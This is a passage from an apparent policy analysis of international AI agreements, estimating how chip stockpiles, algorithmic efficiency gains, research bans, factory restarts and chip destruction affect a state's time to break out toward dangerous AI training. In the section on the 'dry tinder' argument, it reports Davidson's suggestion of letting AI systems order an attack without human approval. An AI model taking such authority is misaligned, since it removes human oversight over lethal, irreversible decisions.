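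Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that work better at larger scale. The clearest case is the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. To do as well as an LSTM, a Transformer needed about a sixth of the compute at 1e15 FLOP and about one twenty-sixth at 3e16 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023, and estimated a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, added 3.7-fold. Smaller improvements brought the total to 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, with the two larger changes accounting for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues had credited the Transformer with only about a fifth of the gains, or nearly two years of progress.

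A developer whose training runs grow every year therefore gets more and more benefit from an old invention, which can look like a stream of new ones in a statistical trend. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the difference using somewhat different figures from the same research. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months along the actual path of growing compute, but about every 13 months, or 1.9-fold a year, with compute fixed at 1e18 FLOP. After five years, the first rate would shrink the critical stockpile to about 330 chips and the second to about 5,100. Even the slower rate depends mostly on the switch to the Transformer, which can't be repeated.

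The baseline for measuring efficiency gains matters for the same reason. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, a sparse design like Beam's. Their efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but it stays at about twice that of an ordinary Transformer. For a sealed stockpile, the right comparison is with the methods developers were using when the chips went into storage, because a rate that starts from 2012 includes gains that the 5e26 target already reflects.

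This bias may be small when the measurements are close together. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a company trains a model with 1e25 FLOP one year and another with 3e25 the next. Matching the second model with the first year's methods would take 1e26 FLOP, so the gain looks more than threefold. If the company tested the new methods at the old scale of 1e25 FLOP, it might find that the old methods needed 2.5e25 to match them, a gain of 2.5-fold. With a gain of 2.5-fold a year, the critical stockpile after five years would be about 1,300 chips instead of 500.

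There is a further effect specific to the formula. As the target falls, the state's training run gets smaller, so each new method might help it less than the one before. Suppose a year's progress is worth threefold to a run of 5e26 FLOP, 2.3-fold to a run a tenth of that size, and 1.7-fold to a run a hundredth of that size, with values in between changing smoothly. The decline then slows down:

| Years after sealing | Same gain at every scale | Smaller gains for smaller runs |
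|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42,000 | 42,000 |
| 2 | 14,000 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,800 |
| 4 | 1,500 | 3,200 |
| 5 | 500 | 1,600 |

This is fairly strong scale dependence, roughly like that between LSTMs and Transformers in the small experiments, and it triples the answer after five years. That correction is substantial, but much smaller than the effect of choosing g = 1.5 instead of 3. It isn't larger because the run doesn't shrink enough. Even after five years at g = 3, the run would use about 2e24 FLOP, far less than Grok 4 but a million times more than the largest of these experiments.

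There is also little evidence for scale dependence at the training sizes relevant to a breakout. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM results stop below 1e17 FLOP and that extending them to 1e23 is a heroic extrapolation. The target here is several thousand times larger than 1e23 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain from the mixture-of-experts design, but Forethought cites studies that found gains of 7-fold at 1e22 FLOP and 20-fold at 1e20, both growing with scale.

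Better data may have the opposite effect. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because a large model has room to learn from poor text as well as good. If so, better data would help more as the state's training run got smaller, and the critical stockpile would fall faster than the last table suggests. Reinforcement learning might instead limit how far the stockpile can fall, because a model that almost never succeeds at a task has little to learn from. Forethought cites work in which small models stopped improving much earlier than large ones. In that case, the critical stockpile would fall for some years and then level off, at a number of chips nobody can yet estimate.

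For the first few years, g = 3 is a reasonable central case and g = 1.5 is a reasonable slow case. Recent catch-up has been faster than threefold a year, and most estimates leave out much of the gain from reinforcement learning. Scale dependence makes a constant threefold gain harder to defend over five years or more, and an agreement might itself slow research.

### A frozen frontier and a moving one

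All the declines above assume a fixed target, such as the frozen frontier. If rivals keep developing models, better algorithms help them too. If the state has the same methods as its rivals and wants to match their best model on the day it breaks out, efficiency cancels out, because each improvement raises both sides' capability by the same factor. Only the physical compute in the rivals' training runs then matters. The earlier comparison with a frontier growing fivefold a year implicitly made this assumption.

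Each year of algorithmic progress the state lacks multiplies the number of chips it needs by g. The table shows the critical stockpile for a six-month window at g = 3, starting from the same 5e26 FLOP.

| What the state has to match | At sealing | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen frontier, with the latest methods | 125,000 | 42,000 | 14,000 |
| Moving frontier, rivals' runs stay the same size, shared methods | 125,000 | 125,000 | 125,000 |
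| Moving frontier, rivals' runs stay the same size, state keeps old methods | 125,000 | 375,000 | 1.1 million |
| Moving frontier, rivals' runs grow fivefold a year, shared methods | 125,000 | 625,000 | 3.1 million |

The middle two rows matter most if Kaplan is right that a developer could stay at the frontier without larger training runs. In that case, after two years a million sealed chips would still be enough for a state that had kept up with research, but slightly too few for one that had not. Knowledge of methods would be worth more than most of the stockpile, and it is much easier to steal.

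A state that falls behind the frontier can still be dangerous, because some capabilities are dangerous even when rivals have better models. Reaching the illustrative dangerous level of 1e28 FLOP would require 2.5 million chips at the start, so the reference stockpile would be too small. A million chips would become enough after 10 months at g = 3, or after a little over two years at g = 1.5. By then the rivals' models might be far ahead, which could help them defend themselves, but the state would still have the capability they had feared.

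## Whether efficiency gains continue under an agreement and after breakout

The critical stockpile falls only if researchers keep finding better methods while the chips are in storage. An agreement would leave researchers fewer chips for experiments and might ban some of their work. After a breakout, the state could use the seized chips for research as well as for training.

### How much compute new ideas need

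The case for expecting further efficiency gains has three premises: good ideas need little compute, researchers will keep thinking regardless of the law, and discoveries spread.

Barnett (2025) tested the first premise in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett, a co-author of the draft treaty, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open models whose developers described their training in detail. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train all the models in the original paper and calculated the combined speed of the hardware.

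Many of the totals are tiny compared with a frontier training run. The experiments in the 2017 Transformer paper took about 4e19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Sixteen H100s at the reference rate could repeat them in under two hours. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible amount of compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and could be tested without a full training run. Some of these still needed many chips at once. Developing ZeRO, a technique for training large models across many chips, took hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

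Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under strict compute limits. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would a cap of eight H100s. The draft treaty is looser than the eight-chip cap, since it allows 16 unmonitored H100e. It also permits training runs of up to 1e22 FLOP without approval, which 16 H100e could complete in about 19 days.

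Losing half of the innovations would not necessarily halve the efficiency gain, because the count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. The Transformer accounts for most of the long-run gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, and its development would have been allowed under both caps. The compute figures also leave out failed experiments and most of the later work that showed the ideas held up in larger models. Closed companies' discoveries and all post-training methods are missing too. On the other hand, researchers short of chips would run smaller experiments and abandon the unpromising ones sooner. Barnett suggests that scarcity might also steer them towards methods that suit small training runs. Those methods would shrink the critical stockpile fastest.

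Strict caps may slow research more in the future than they would have in the past. The compute used per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38) among innovations that used a significant amount. If that continued until 2028, the median innovation would take 1e24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A group with 16 chips would need five years for one such project. But part of the growth probably reflects the hardware available to researchers, since those with more of it tended to use more compute.

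The second premise is true but limited, because thinking alone only produces candidate ideas, and experiments are needed to show which of them work. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book, argues that building superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task) with current methods would kill everyone. The book's website calls for a research ban, but *Why a research ban?* concedes there that no law can stop scientists from thinking about efficiency.

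AI developers use discoveries made elsewhere. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, 12 came from outside DeepSeek. The true share may be higher, because developers tend to cite their own work. Google published the Transformer, and its competitors built their businesses on it. But a large collection of reinforcement-learning tasks, or software tuned for one company's cluster, is harder to copy than a new model design.

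### What a research ban could slow

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for the draft treaty's restrictions on research. Steady efficiency gains would force inspectors to watch ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Progress can also come in jumps with little warning, such as the 7.2-fold saving in compute that Ho and colleagues credit to the Transformer. Finally, an approach other than deep learning, which all of today's leading models use, might need so little hardware that counting chips would no longer help.

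The ban would cover research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, while allowing specialised work such as research on self-driving cars. Training runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP would need approval and could use only approved methods. An inspector who found an unfamiliar method in one of these runs would have evidence that someone had done forbidden research. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to track through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

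This would probably deter companies, which need staff, money and customers. It would be much less effective against three people with 16 chips in an office, or a government running a secret programme. Barnett's results suggest that such groups could still make useful discoveries.

The lack of large training runs would also slow progress because nobody could check whether a method that works at 1e21 FLOP also works at 1e26. One participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion of its plan for AI estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, and so doubts that a small laboratory would find a way to reach superintelligence with little compute. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* similarly argues that big leaps which work with far less compute than the frontier uses have been rare. The 90% is a guess, because scale dependence has been measured only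 at scales well below those that matter here. The Transformer also shows that a method can be discovered with little compute even if it helps mainly at large scale. Researchers under an agreement might find several such methods without knowing how good they were, and a state that broke out would be the first to find out.

The table shows how slower research would change the critical stockpile of 125,000 chips, which is based on Grok 4's training compute and a six-month window. "Half" means each year brings as much progress as six months did before.

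| Pace of research | Gain per year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 | 4,600 | 500 | 2 |
| Half | 1.7 | 24,000 | 8,000 | 500 |
| A sixth | 1.2 | 72,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |

The 2 in the first row is mainly a reason not to extrapolate a threefold annual gain over ten years. The last row matters more to an agreement's designers. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, and even at 1.2-fold a year the critical stockpile would fall to about 3,300 chips after 20 years. Even if a ban removed five-sixths of all progress, the parties would still have to lower their chip limits from time to time.

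### Methods that everyone knows and nobody may use

An agreement could let research continue but control which results developers use. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, sets out this approach as Plan A in *AI 2040*. Under this plan, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, and all AI research becomes public. From about 2030, they hold back software progress while computing hardware keeps growing. A consortium of governments decides which published algorithms are too dangerous to use.

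Some readers thought Plan A did far too little to slow research. One argued in the AI Futures Project's discussion that if researchers could talk and publish freely, they would probably find an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. The critic wanted criminal penalties for passing on advanced knowledge, security clearances for researchers, and Chinese and American officials permanently present in each other's laboratories. Another participant replied that this was overstated, because the plan contains significant measures to slow algorithmic progress.

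Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, saw some benefit in restricting what researchers tell each other, but thought it would make AI risks and the companies' safety claims harder for the public to judge. Another objection, about stability, was that if officials from both countries sat in every laboratory, both governments would learn of an extremely efficient algorithm, and either could run it in secret. The critic accepted that this would be very bad, and mainly hoped to buy time.

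In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson points out that publishing methods while banning their use builds up a store of unused improvements, and that a country that broke the deal could gain a large advantage almost instantly by using them all. Suppose published methods become three times as efficient each year while permitted training stays with the methods of the first year. After three years, an inspector who looked only at permitted training would still put the critical stockpile at 125,000 chips, but with the banned methods it would be 4,600.

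The effect is as serious for a large stockpile. A state with a million chips would need 12 months after breakout to reach 1e28 FLOP, the illustrative dangerous level. If it had stored up three years of more efficient training methods, it would reach the same capability with 3.7e26 FLOP, 2.2 months after breakout.

Most pretraining methods help only if the state trains a new model, so "almost instantly" is too strong for them. Improvements to reinforcement learning, or to how a model reasons when it answers, could reach existing models in days or weeks. The state would also be combining methods that nobody had tried together at full size, and in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments the combined gain fell well short of the product of the separate gains. If only half the progress in the three-year store worked at the first attempt, the gain would be about fivefold instead of 27-fold, the critical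 stockpile would be 24,000 chips, and a million chips would reach the dangerous level in 3.9 months. A state that had already tested combinations on small permitted runs would do better.

Publication does help the other parties in one way, because they can read the same papers, estimate how large the store has become, and lower the limit on sealed chips to match. If a state's researchers had made the same discoveries in secret, nobody else would know the limit was out of date. Publication also gives a company less reason to pay for research, because it can't keep its discoveries from competitors.

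Even a complete research ban would leave a store of unused methods and ideas. Companies would enter the agreement with methods they had never published or had not yet put into a finished model. Researchers who couldn't run experiments for five years would return with the untested ideas they had built up in that time. Most of these ideas would fail, but a state with a million chips could test many of them quickly.

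### AI researchers on the seized chips

After breakout, the state can use some of the chips to run AI systems that do research. A model using 234 billion parameters per token, ten times as many as Beam, needs about 4.7e11 FLOP to produce one token. If an H100 generating text reaches a tenth of its 16-bit peak, it produces around 200 tokens a second, enough for four copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each. As a rough estimate, a tenth of the reference stockpile could therefore run about 400,000 copies, compared with the thousands or tens of thousands of people who have the skills to do this research today. But the copies would have the same blind spots, and they would compete with the training run for chips to test their ideas.

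How much AI would speed up research depends on how good the models are. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that progress is already 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. They expect that during 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI researchers working without humans will outperform the best human team working without AI.

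Others are less sure. IFP finds good evidence that companies are moving quickly towards automated research, but says the resulting acceleration is less well understood. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model by assuming that AI learns more slowly to judge whether a measured improvement has real value, since that is hard to check. In the adapted model, AI first outperforms top experts at virtually everything in February 2029, compared with June 2027 under the original assumption.

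Whether efficiency gains continue after a breakout also depends on when the agreement began. If it took effect before anyone had an AI system fully capable of doing research, the state would have to build one first or rely on whatever model weights it had kept.

A recent decision by Anthropic gives some idea of how much research matters compared with a single large training run. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in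 the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The main reason is that Anthropic postponed a training run but continued its research. If efficiency improves threefold a year, six weeks of research cuts the compute needed by about 12%, so better methods alone would recover 11 days of the six weeks on a three-month run. The rest presumably comes from other work the company can do in the meantime. Its staff can run experiments and give existing models more reinforcement learning, and those models continue to help with the research.

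Keeping new models out of research causes a longer delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if it did so throughout the period of rapid progress, fully automated AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. These delays aren't directly comparable with the training delay, which happens once, because the wait applies to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that even a long wait has a limited effect because researchers carry on with the best model they already have, which is only slightly behind.

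These estimates come from one model of AI progress and describe a company with all its chips running. They still suggest that stopping only the largest training runs under an agreement would do little to keep the critical stockpile from falling. They also suggest that efficiency could improve during the dead month after a breakout, because the state's researchers could keep working with the chips they were allowed before. If efficiency grew threefold a year, they would need 9% less compute for the same result by the time the first seized chips started.

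The next table shows how much efficiency gains made after breakout could add to the reference stockpile's first six months. The last column gives effective compute, which counts efficiency gains since month zero. The fastest case comes from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which gives a 57% chance that fully automated research would fit at least three years of overall AI progress into one year without additional compute. Software normally supplies about half of progress, so getting three years of progress from software alone would take six years' worth of normal software gains, or 729-fold at threefold a year. Forethought warns against trusting its exact numbers.

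| Progress after breakout | Efficiency gain by month six | Effective compute by month six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4e27 FLOP |
| Threefold a year | 1.7 | 5.8e27 FLOP |
| Threefold a year, sped up 1.7 times | 2.5 | 7.5e27 FLOP |
| Six years of software gains in one year | 27 | 4.3e28 FLOP |

These figures are upper limits because they assume that the state can use every improvement immediately, even in the middle of a run, and that it uses all million chips for training. If it gave half of them to AI researchers, it would need methods twice as efficient to get the same training from the other half. Doubling efficiency would take seven and a half months if efficiency tripled each year, but only five or six weeks in the fastest case.

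Ordinary progress after breakout therefore makes a modest difference over six months, and a smaller one than a few years of stored-up methods would make. If three years of forbidden improvements all worked, they would give the same 27-fold gain from the first day of training. The state would then have the equivalent of 1.1e29 FLOP by month six, 2.5 times as much as in the fastest case in the table.

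### The "dry tinder" argument

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, and the better systems that result speed it up further. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make this loop run about five times as fast. Davidson uses this figure to argue that Plan A could make a failed agreement more dangerous than no agreement, because the extra computing hardware built up under the agreement would speed up an intelligence explosion.

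In Plan A, the world's compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and roughly another 100-fold by 2040. Each tenfold increase makes an explosion five times as fast, so it would be 25 times as fast in 2033 and 625 times as fast in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year with the hardware of 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. Davidson accepts that someone who already considers disaster almost certain has little to lose from this. The plan looks much worse to someone who thinks a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion.

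The calculation extrapolates one estimate across four orders of magnitude. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* also objected that research needs more than compute. If an experiment takes a week, more chips don't make the week shorter. Fitting a year of progress into a day would mean getting around almost every such delay immediately, with no time to find out whether the shortcuts worked. This objection is strong against the 14-hour figure but weaker against the two-week one. Another reader saw no explosion approaching, because current models take too long to learn new skills in depth, but still considered the hardware dangerous because whoever eventually found a better method, human or AI, could use all of it.

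The same estimate gives a less dramatic result for sealed chips. Suppose a state has 100,000 permitted chips, on which an intelligence explosion would take a year. Seizing a million sealed chips would give it 11 times as much compute and make the explosion about 5.4 times as fast, so it would take around ten weeks if all the chips were running from the start. With the reference dead time and ramp, it would take nearly four months. Plan A's data centres are already running when the deal fails, so they avoid this delay.

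The AI Futures Project knew of the problem and proposes arranging in advance for each country to be able to destroy the other's hardware. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the other country. If either country broke the deal, the other would withhold the messages and destroy the data centres, so each government would know that it would lose the hardware it needed to benefit from cheating.

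Davidson doubts that this would work. Detection might take days, which could be too long in a very fast explosion. The country breaking the deal might have disabled the shutdown mechanism and sent troops to guard the sites. The most serious doubt is whether the other government would carry out the strike. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to strike first, but this plan needs a government to be willing to strike even though its own data centres would probably be destroyed in return. The country that cheated could have copied its models and methods elsewhere by then, so the strike might not even leave the two sides level. To prevent rapid rebuilding, the strike would also have to hit chip factories and the robots that build them, which by the 2030s could be most of the economy. As a possible remedy, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the attack without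 human approval.

A sealed stockpile would be easier to destroy in some ways. Nobody depends on the chips for a service, so the immediate economic loss is smaller, and in the reference case other governments have a month before the government that breaks out does any training. But Plan A exempts the chips that countries hold in cold storage from this threat, and a store on a country's own territory is harder to attack than a data centre next door to its rival. The best moment to act would also pass quickly, because there would be no single target once several hundred lorries had taken the chips to different sites.

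Davidson leans towards the opposite policy, at least at first, of halting chip production and data centre construction while letting software improve slowly under supervision. Governments could add hardware later if that proved safer, but would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built. However, better software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Davidson suggests tighter security and a preference for methods that work well only on very large clusters or specialised chips. That would help against a small hidden project, but much less against a state that seized a million chips, because it would have a large cluster of its own. If software efficiency tripled every year, the gains would match Plan A's first 100-fold increase in compute within about four years, so a fixed limit on sealed chips would last only if software improved much more slowly than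 that.

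## The same calculation when the chips were destroyed

If the parties destroy their surplus chips instead of sealing them, a state that breaks the agreement has to get new ones. Its progress then depends on how soon factories can deliver chips and how many they deliver each month. Month zero is now the day the state openly breaks the agreement and starts collecting new chips.

### Training compute from a flow of new chips

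Suppose m new chips arrive each month after a restart delay of D months, and each performs F FLOP a month. If every chip starts work on arrival, the state has m(t − D) chips running at month t, and together they perform mF(t − D) FLOP a month. The total so far is again the area of a triangle:

total = m × F × (t − D)² / 2

This is the ramp formula for a sealed stockpile in another form. The reference ramp is in effect a flow of 500,000 chips a month that stops after two months, whereas a factory keeps delivering. Solving for the time needed to reach a target C gives:

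time = D + √(2C / (m × F))

Suppose the target is 5e26 FLOP, roughly Grok 4's training compute. If the agreement has closed the factories, they take 12 months to restart and then deliver 100,000 H100e a month. The state needs another 3.2 months to reach the target, so it gets there at about month 15, with some 320,000 chips. If the factories never stopped and deliver 1 million H100e a month, the state needs one month, plus the time to get each chip running.

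If that bring-up takes a month, the two cases take 16 months and 2 months. A sealed stockpile of a million chips with the reference delays takes 2.4 months, so a state with working factories and no stockpile could be slightly faster than one with a stockpile and no factories. The next table also covers a state that has both.

| Factories | Million chips sealed | Million chips destroyed |
|---|---|---|
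| Closed, 12-month restart, then 100,000 a month | 2.4 months | 16 months |
| Delivering 1 million a month | 1.8 months | 2 months |

Destroying the stockpile delays the state by almost 14 months in the first row and by less than a week in the second. Destruction therefore delays the state only to the extent that the agreement also restrains production.

Working factories matter even more for a larger target, because the number of chips keeps growing. With a sealed stockpile of a million chips, a state would need 12 months to reach 1e28 FLOP, the illustrative dangerous level. With factories delivering a million chips a month, it would need about five and a half months, including bring-up.

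The 15-month figure depends on the factories returning to a steady output at once. If they took half a year to climb to 100,000 chips a month, the state would reach 5e26 FLOP between months 17 and 18. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year while the state waited for its factories, however, it could reach the same capability just before month 14.

### How many chips the factories make

A million H100e a month is less than the world already produces. Epoch AI's sales estimates for the third quarter of 2025 add up to about 2.7 million chips, or 3.9 million H100e, which is 1.3 million H100e a month. With 2.5-fold annual growth, the rate a year later would be about 3.2 million a month.

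Even if the parties destroyed all of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, factories would replace them in about 15 months at the 2025 production rate, or about six months at the estimated 2026 rate.

An agreement that destroyed only finished chips could also leave more than three times the reference stockpile still in production. To work out when manufacturers use their supplies, Epoch AI assumes a lag of 12 weeks between making a chip's processor and selling the finished product, and 8 weeks for its memory and packaging. At 1.3 million H100e a month, 12 weeks of production is about 3.6 million H100e.

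But no single state could count on the world's whole output. Most leading-edge production is in Taiwan, and a government that broke the agreement would probably lose access to foreign factories. If a country has no advanced factories of its own, destroying its chips could work well even if production continued elsewhere, as long as the other parties stopped selling to it.

China makes some AI chips itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei sold 200,000 AI chips in the third quarter of 2025, equal to about 44,000 H100e a month. At that rate, China would reach 5e26 FLOP in just under five months, or about six if bring-up takes a month. That is much slower than with a sealed stockpile of a million chips, but much faster than if its factories had to restart from nothing. China struggles to make some parts, including high-bandwidth memory, so its output might fall if imports stopped.

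### How long a closed factory takes to restart

Chip factories (fabs) are slow to restart even after short stoppages. The chipmaker NXP normally takes about a week to shut down one of its Austin fabs safely and two more weeks to restart it. In February 2021, a winter storm cut off electricity, gas and water at both its Austin sites. The utilities returned later that month, but in mid-March staff were still checking that the buildings were safe. Each fab had nearly 1,000 machines to test. The cold had also burst pipes in the air-handling units, and workers had to remove part of the roof to replace them.

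A month later, a fire damaged 23 machines at the Naka fab of Renesas, another maker of car chips. The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Renesas Resumes Semiconductor Production One Month After Factory Fire* reports that production resumed in mid-April, but that the company expected supply to take more than three months to return to normal. Evertiq's *Renesas is back to 100% after the fire* reports that the fab was back at full production on 24 June. According to SemiMedia, Renesas expected shipments to recover around the third week of July, about four months after the fire.

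Part of that delay comes from manufacturing. A silicon wafer goes through up to 1,000 steps over several months, and a stoppage often ruins it, as the consultant Pareekh Jain explains in Business Today's *Why chip fabs can't afford to stop* (2026). A restarted fab may have to begin with no wafers in production, so it would ship few chips for its first two or three months.

Both companies were recovering from stoppages that lasted weeks, and they make less advanced chips than those used for AI. A fab that had been closed for years would also have lost staff and suppliers, so the 12 months in the first case is an assumption. Much would depend on what the owners intended when they closed the fab. Semiconductor Digest distinguishes permanent closure from temporary closure, in which the owner preserves the equipment so that production can resume. Reviving an old site can still be a major project.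 In 2022 Renesas announced that it would invest 90 billion yen to restart its Kofu factory, according to S&P Global's *Renesas to restart operation at Japanese factory to boost power semiconductor production* (2022), although that included converting the factory to make a different kind of chip.

If the parties dismantled the fabs, a state would have to build new ones. The engineering firm Exyte estimates that building a fab takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States (relayed by fansink in *Building A Chipmaking Fab In The US Costs Twice As Much*). The table adds three months to each for making the first chips. It leaves out bring-up and the time to replace any specialised machines the parties had also destroyed.

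| State of the factories | First new AI chips | 5e26 FLOP at 100,000 H100e a month | At 1 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making AI chips | at once | 3.2 months | 1 month |
| Making only other chips | 3 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| Closed, equipment preserved | 12 months | 15 months | 13 months |
| Dismantled, rebuilt in Taiwan | 22 months | 25 months | 23 months |
| Dismantled, rebuilt in the United States | 41 months | 44 months | 42 months |

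The second row is probably closer to what governments would agree to than the third. The fabs that make AI processors can also make smartphone chips, and closing them would disrupt much more than AI. But a fab that stayed open for phone chips would keep its staff, suppliers and working machines, so a state that controlled it could switch it back to AI processors in roughly the time a wafer takes to go through the line. Also closing the lines that make high-bandwidth memory or package the finished chips would lengthen the delay, since an AI chip needs both.

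### Checking that production has stopped

Inspectors would have few sites to watch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that fewer than 20 fabs are needed for AI chips. According to the treaty notes on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants support. Satellite images and electricity monitoring could confirm that a fab had shut down, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). If a fab stayed open for other products, inspectors would have to check what it made. They could recognise today's AI chips by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for matrix multiplication.

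Secretly replacing the destroyed chips is unlikely for now, because a fab that can make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that hidden data centres would become a problem for inspectors before hidden fabs did.

Most of these proposals still favour monitored production over a complete halt. *How to Catch a GPU* would track each new chip from the fab to a controlled data centre and, following Scher and colleagues, stop production only at fabs that inspectors could not track. The treaty notes treat a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring proved infeasible or smuggling could not be prevented, because a ban would lose the chips' value in permitted uses. The notes recommend more caution about manufacturing equipment than about chips. A chip is typically useful for a few years, but a country that joined the treaty, built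 up its own chip industry and then withdrew could keep making chips for many years. The production formula supports that caution, since compute from a seized stockpile grows in proportion to time once the chips are all running, while compute from a working factory grows with the square of time.

### Destroying a share of the chips

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has proposed a simpler deal, in which the United States and China each destroy a fraction of their chips when AI reaches some level of capability. Greenblatt accepts that a well-run comprehensive agreement would be better, because the chips could keep doing safety research or ordinary economic work. But it is hard to verify that nobody is using a working chip to make AI more capable, and easy to verify that a chip has been destroyed. Inspectors also need to check a destroyed chip only once, but must watch a sealed one for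 as long as the agreement lasts.

The most obvious objection to destroying the chips is the lost civilian value, since even an old AI chip can do useful work. The nuclear arms reductions under the START treaties are a possible precedent, but a warhead beyond what a country needs for deterrence contributes almost nothing to its economy.

A second objection is that each side has to know how many chips the other has. Greenblatt thinks intelligence agencies could probably estimate this to within 5%, partly because companies have had little reason so far to hide their purchases, and that this would be enough for a minimal deal. Public estimates are much less precise. SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg differ by 50% on how many chips Huawei made in 2025. Governments could open their records, but China might not trust American companies' production figures, and the United States might not trust China's.

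Small counting errors matter more as the cuts get deeper. Suppose a country must destroy 90% of its chips, but the other side has missed 5% of the stock. The country keeps the permitted 10% and the hidden 5%, so it has 15% left, which is 50% more than intended. With a 50% cut, the same error would leave it with only 10% more than intended. With a 99% cut, it would have six times the intended amount.

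The error could easily exceed 5%. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power. If inspectors counted only legal sales and domestic production, a 90% cut could leave China with more than 40% of its chips. Under an agreement to seal the stock, the same hidden chips would remain unsealed, but they would be a smaller share of what a state could use after a breakout, because it would also have the sealed chips.

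Even if every chip were counted, a 90% cut would leave the country with the most chips a great deal of computing power. The United States would keep about 1.4 million H100e of its stock at the end of 2025, and China about 200,000. These chips would already be running, so the United States could reach 5e26 FLOP in about 11 days and China in two and a half months. If China had also hidden 5% of its stock and had it ready to use, it would need less than two months. A proportional cut could still slow both countries' research, but that is a more modest aim than keeping every party months or years away from a dangerous model.

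### When new chips are faster than the ones destroyed

The calculations above count new chips in H100e, but factories that resumed production would not be making H100s. Nvidia's B200 is worth about 2.5 H100e. If the restarted factories delivered 100,000 B200s a month instead of 100,000 H100e, the state would reach 5e26 FLOP at month 14 instead of month 15. The gain is small partly because most of the wait is spent restarting the factories. Also, when chips arrive at a steady rate, cumulative compute grows with the square of time, so chips that are four times as fast only halve the time needed after production resumes.

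Faster chips are also easier to install, because about 400,000 B200s would match a million H100s and draw less power. At the prices Epoch AI uses, the chips sold in the third quarter of 2025 cost about $13 billion per million H100e, roughly half the $25 billion for a million H100s. A state could put the faster chips in the halls that held the destroyed ones, so inspectors would need to keep watching those halls.

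The difference grows if chip development continues during the agreement. Performance per chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. After five more years at that rate, a new chip would do the work of about ten old ones, and a factory making 100,000 a month would match the computing power of the million sealed chips in one month. Future gains may be slower, because part of the past improvement came from using less precise numbers, and developers have little room left to reduce precision.

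Destroying a million old chips would achieve little if the factories kept running. If the agreement had closed the factories and stopped work on new designs, the sealed chips would still be a state's fastest way back to large-scale training, and destroying them would delay that return about as much as it would have on the agreement's first day.

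## How large a stockpile an agreement could tolerate

The critical stockpile depends on the target and response window that governments choose. Negotiators faced a similar choice over Iran's nuclear programme, and their solution is a useful starting point for AI chips.

### Breakout time in nuclear arms control

For a country that enriches uranium, breakout time is how long it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it stopped respecting its limits:

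breakout time = set-up time + enrichment work still to do / enrichment work per month

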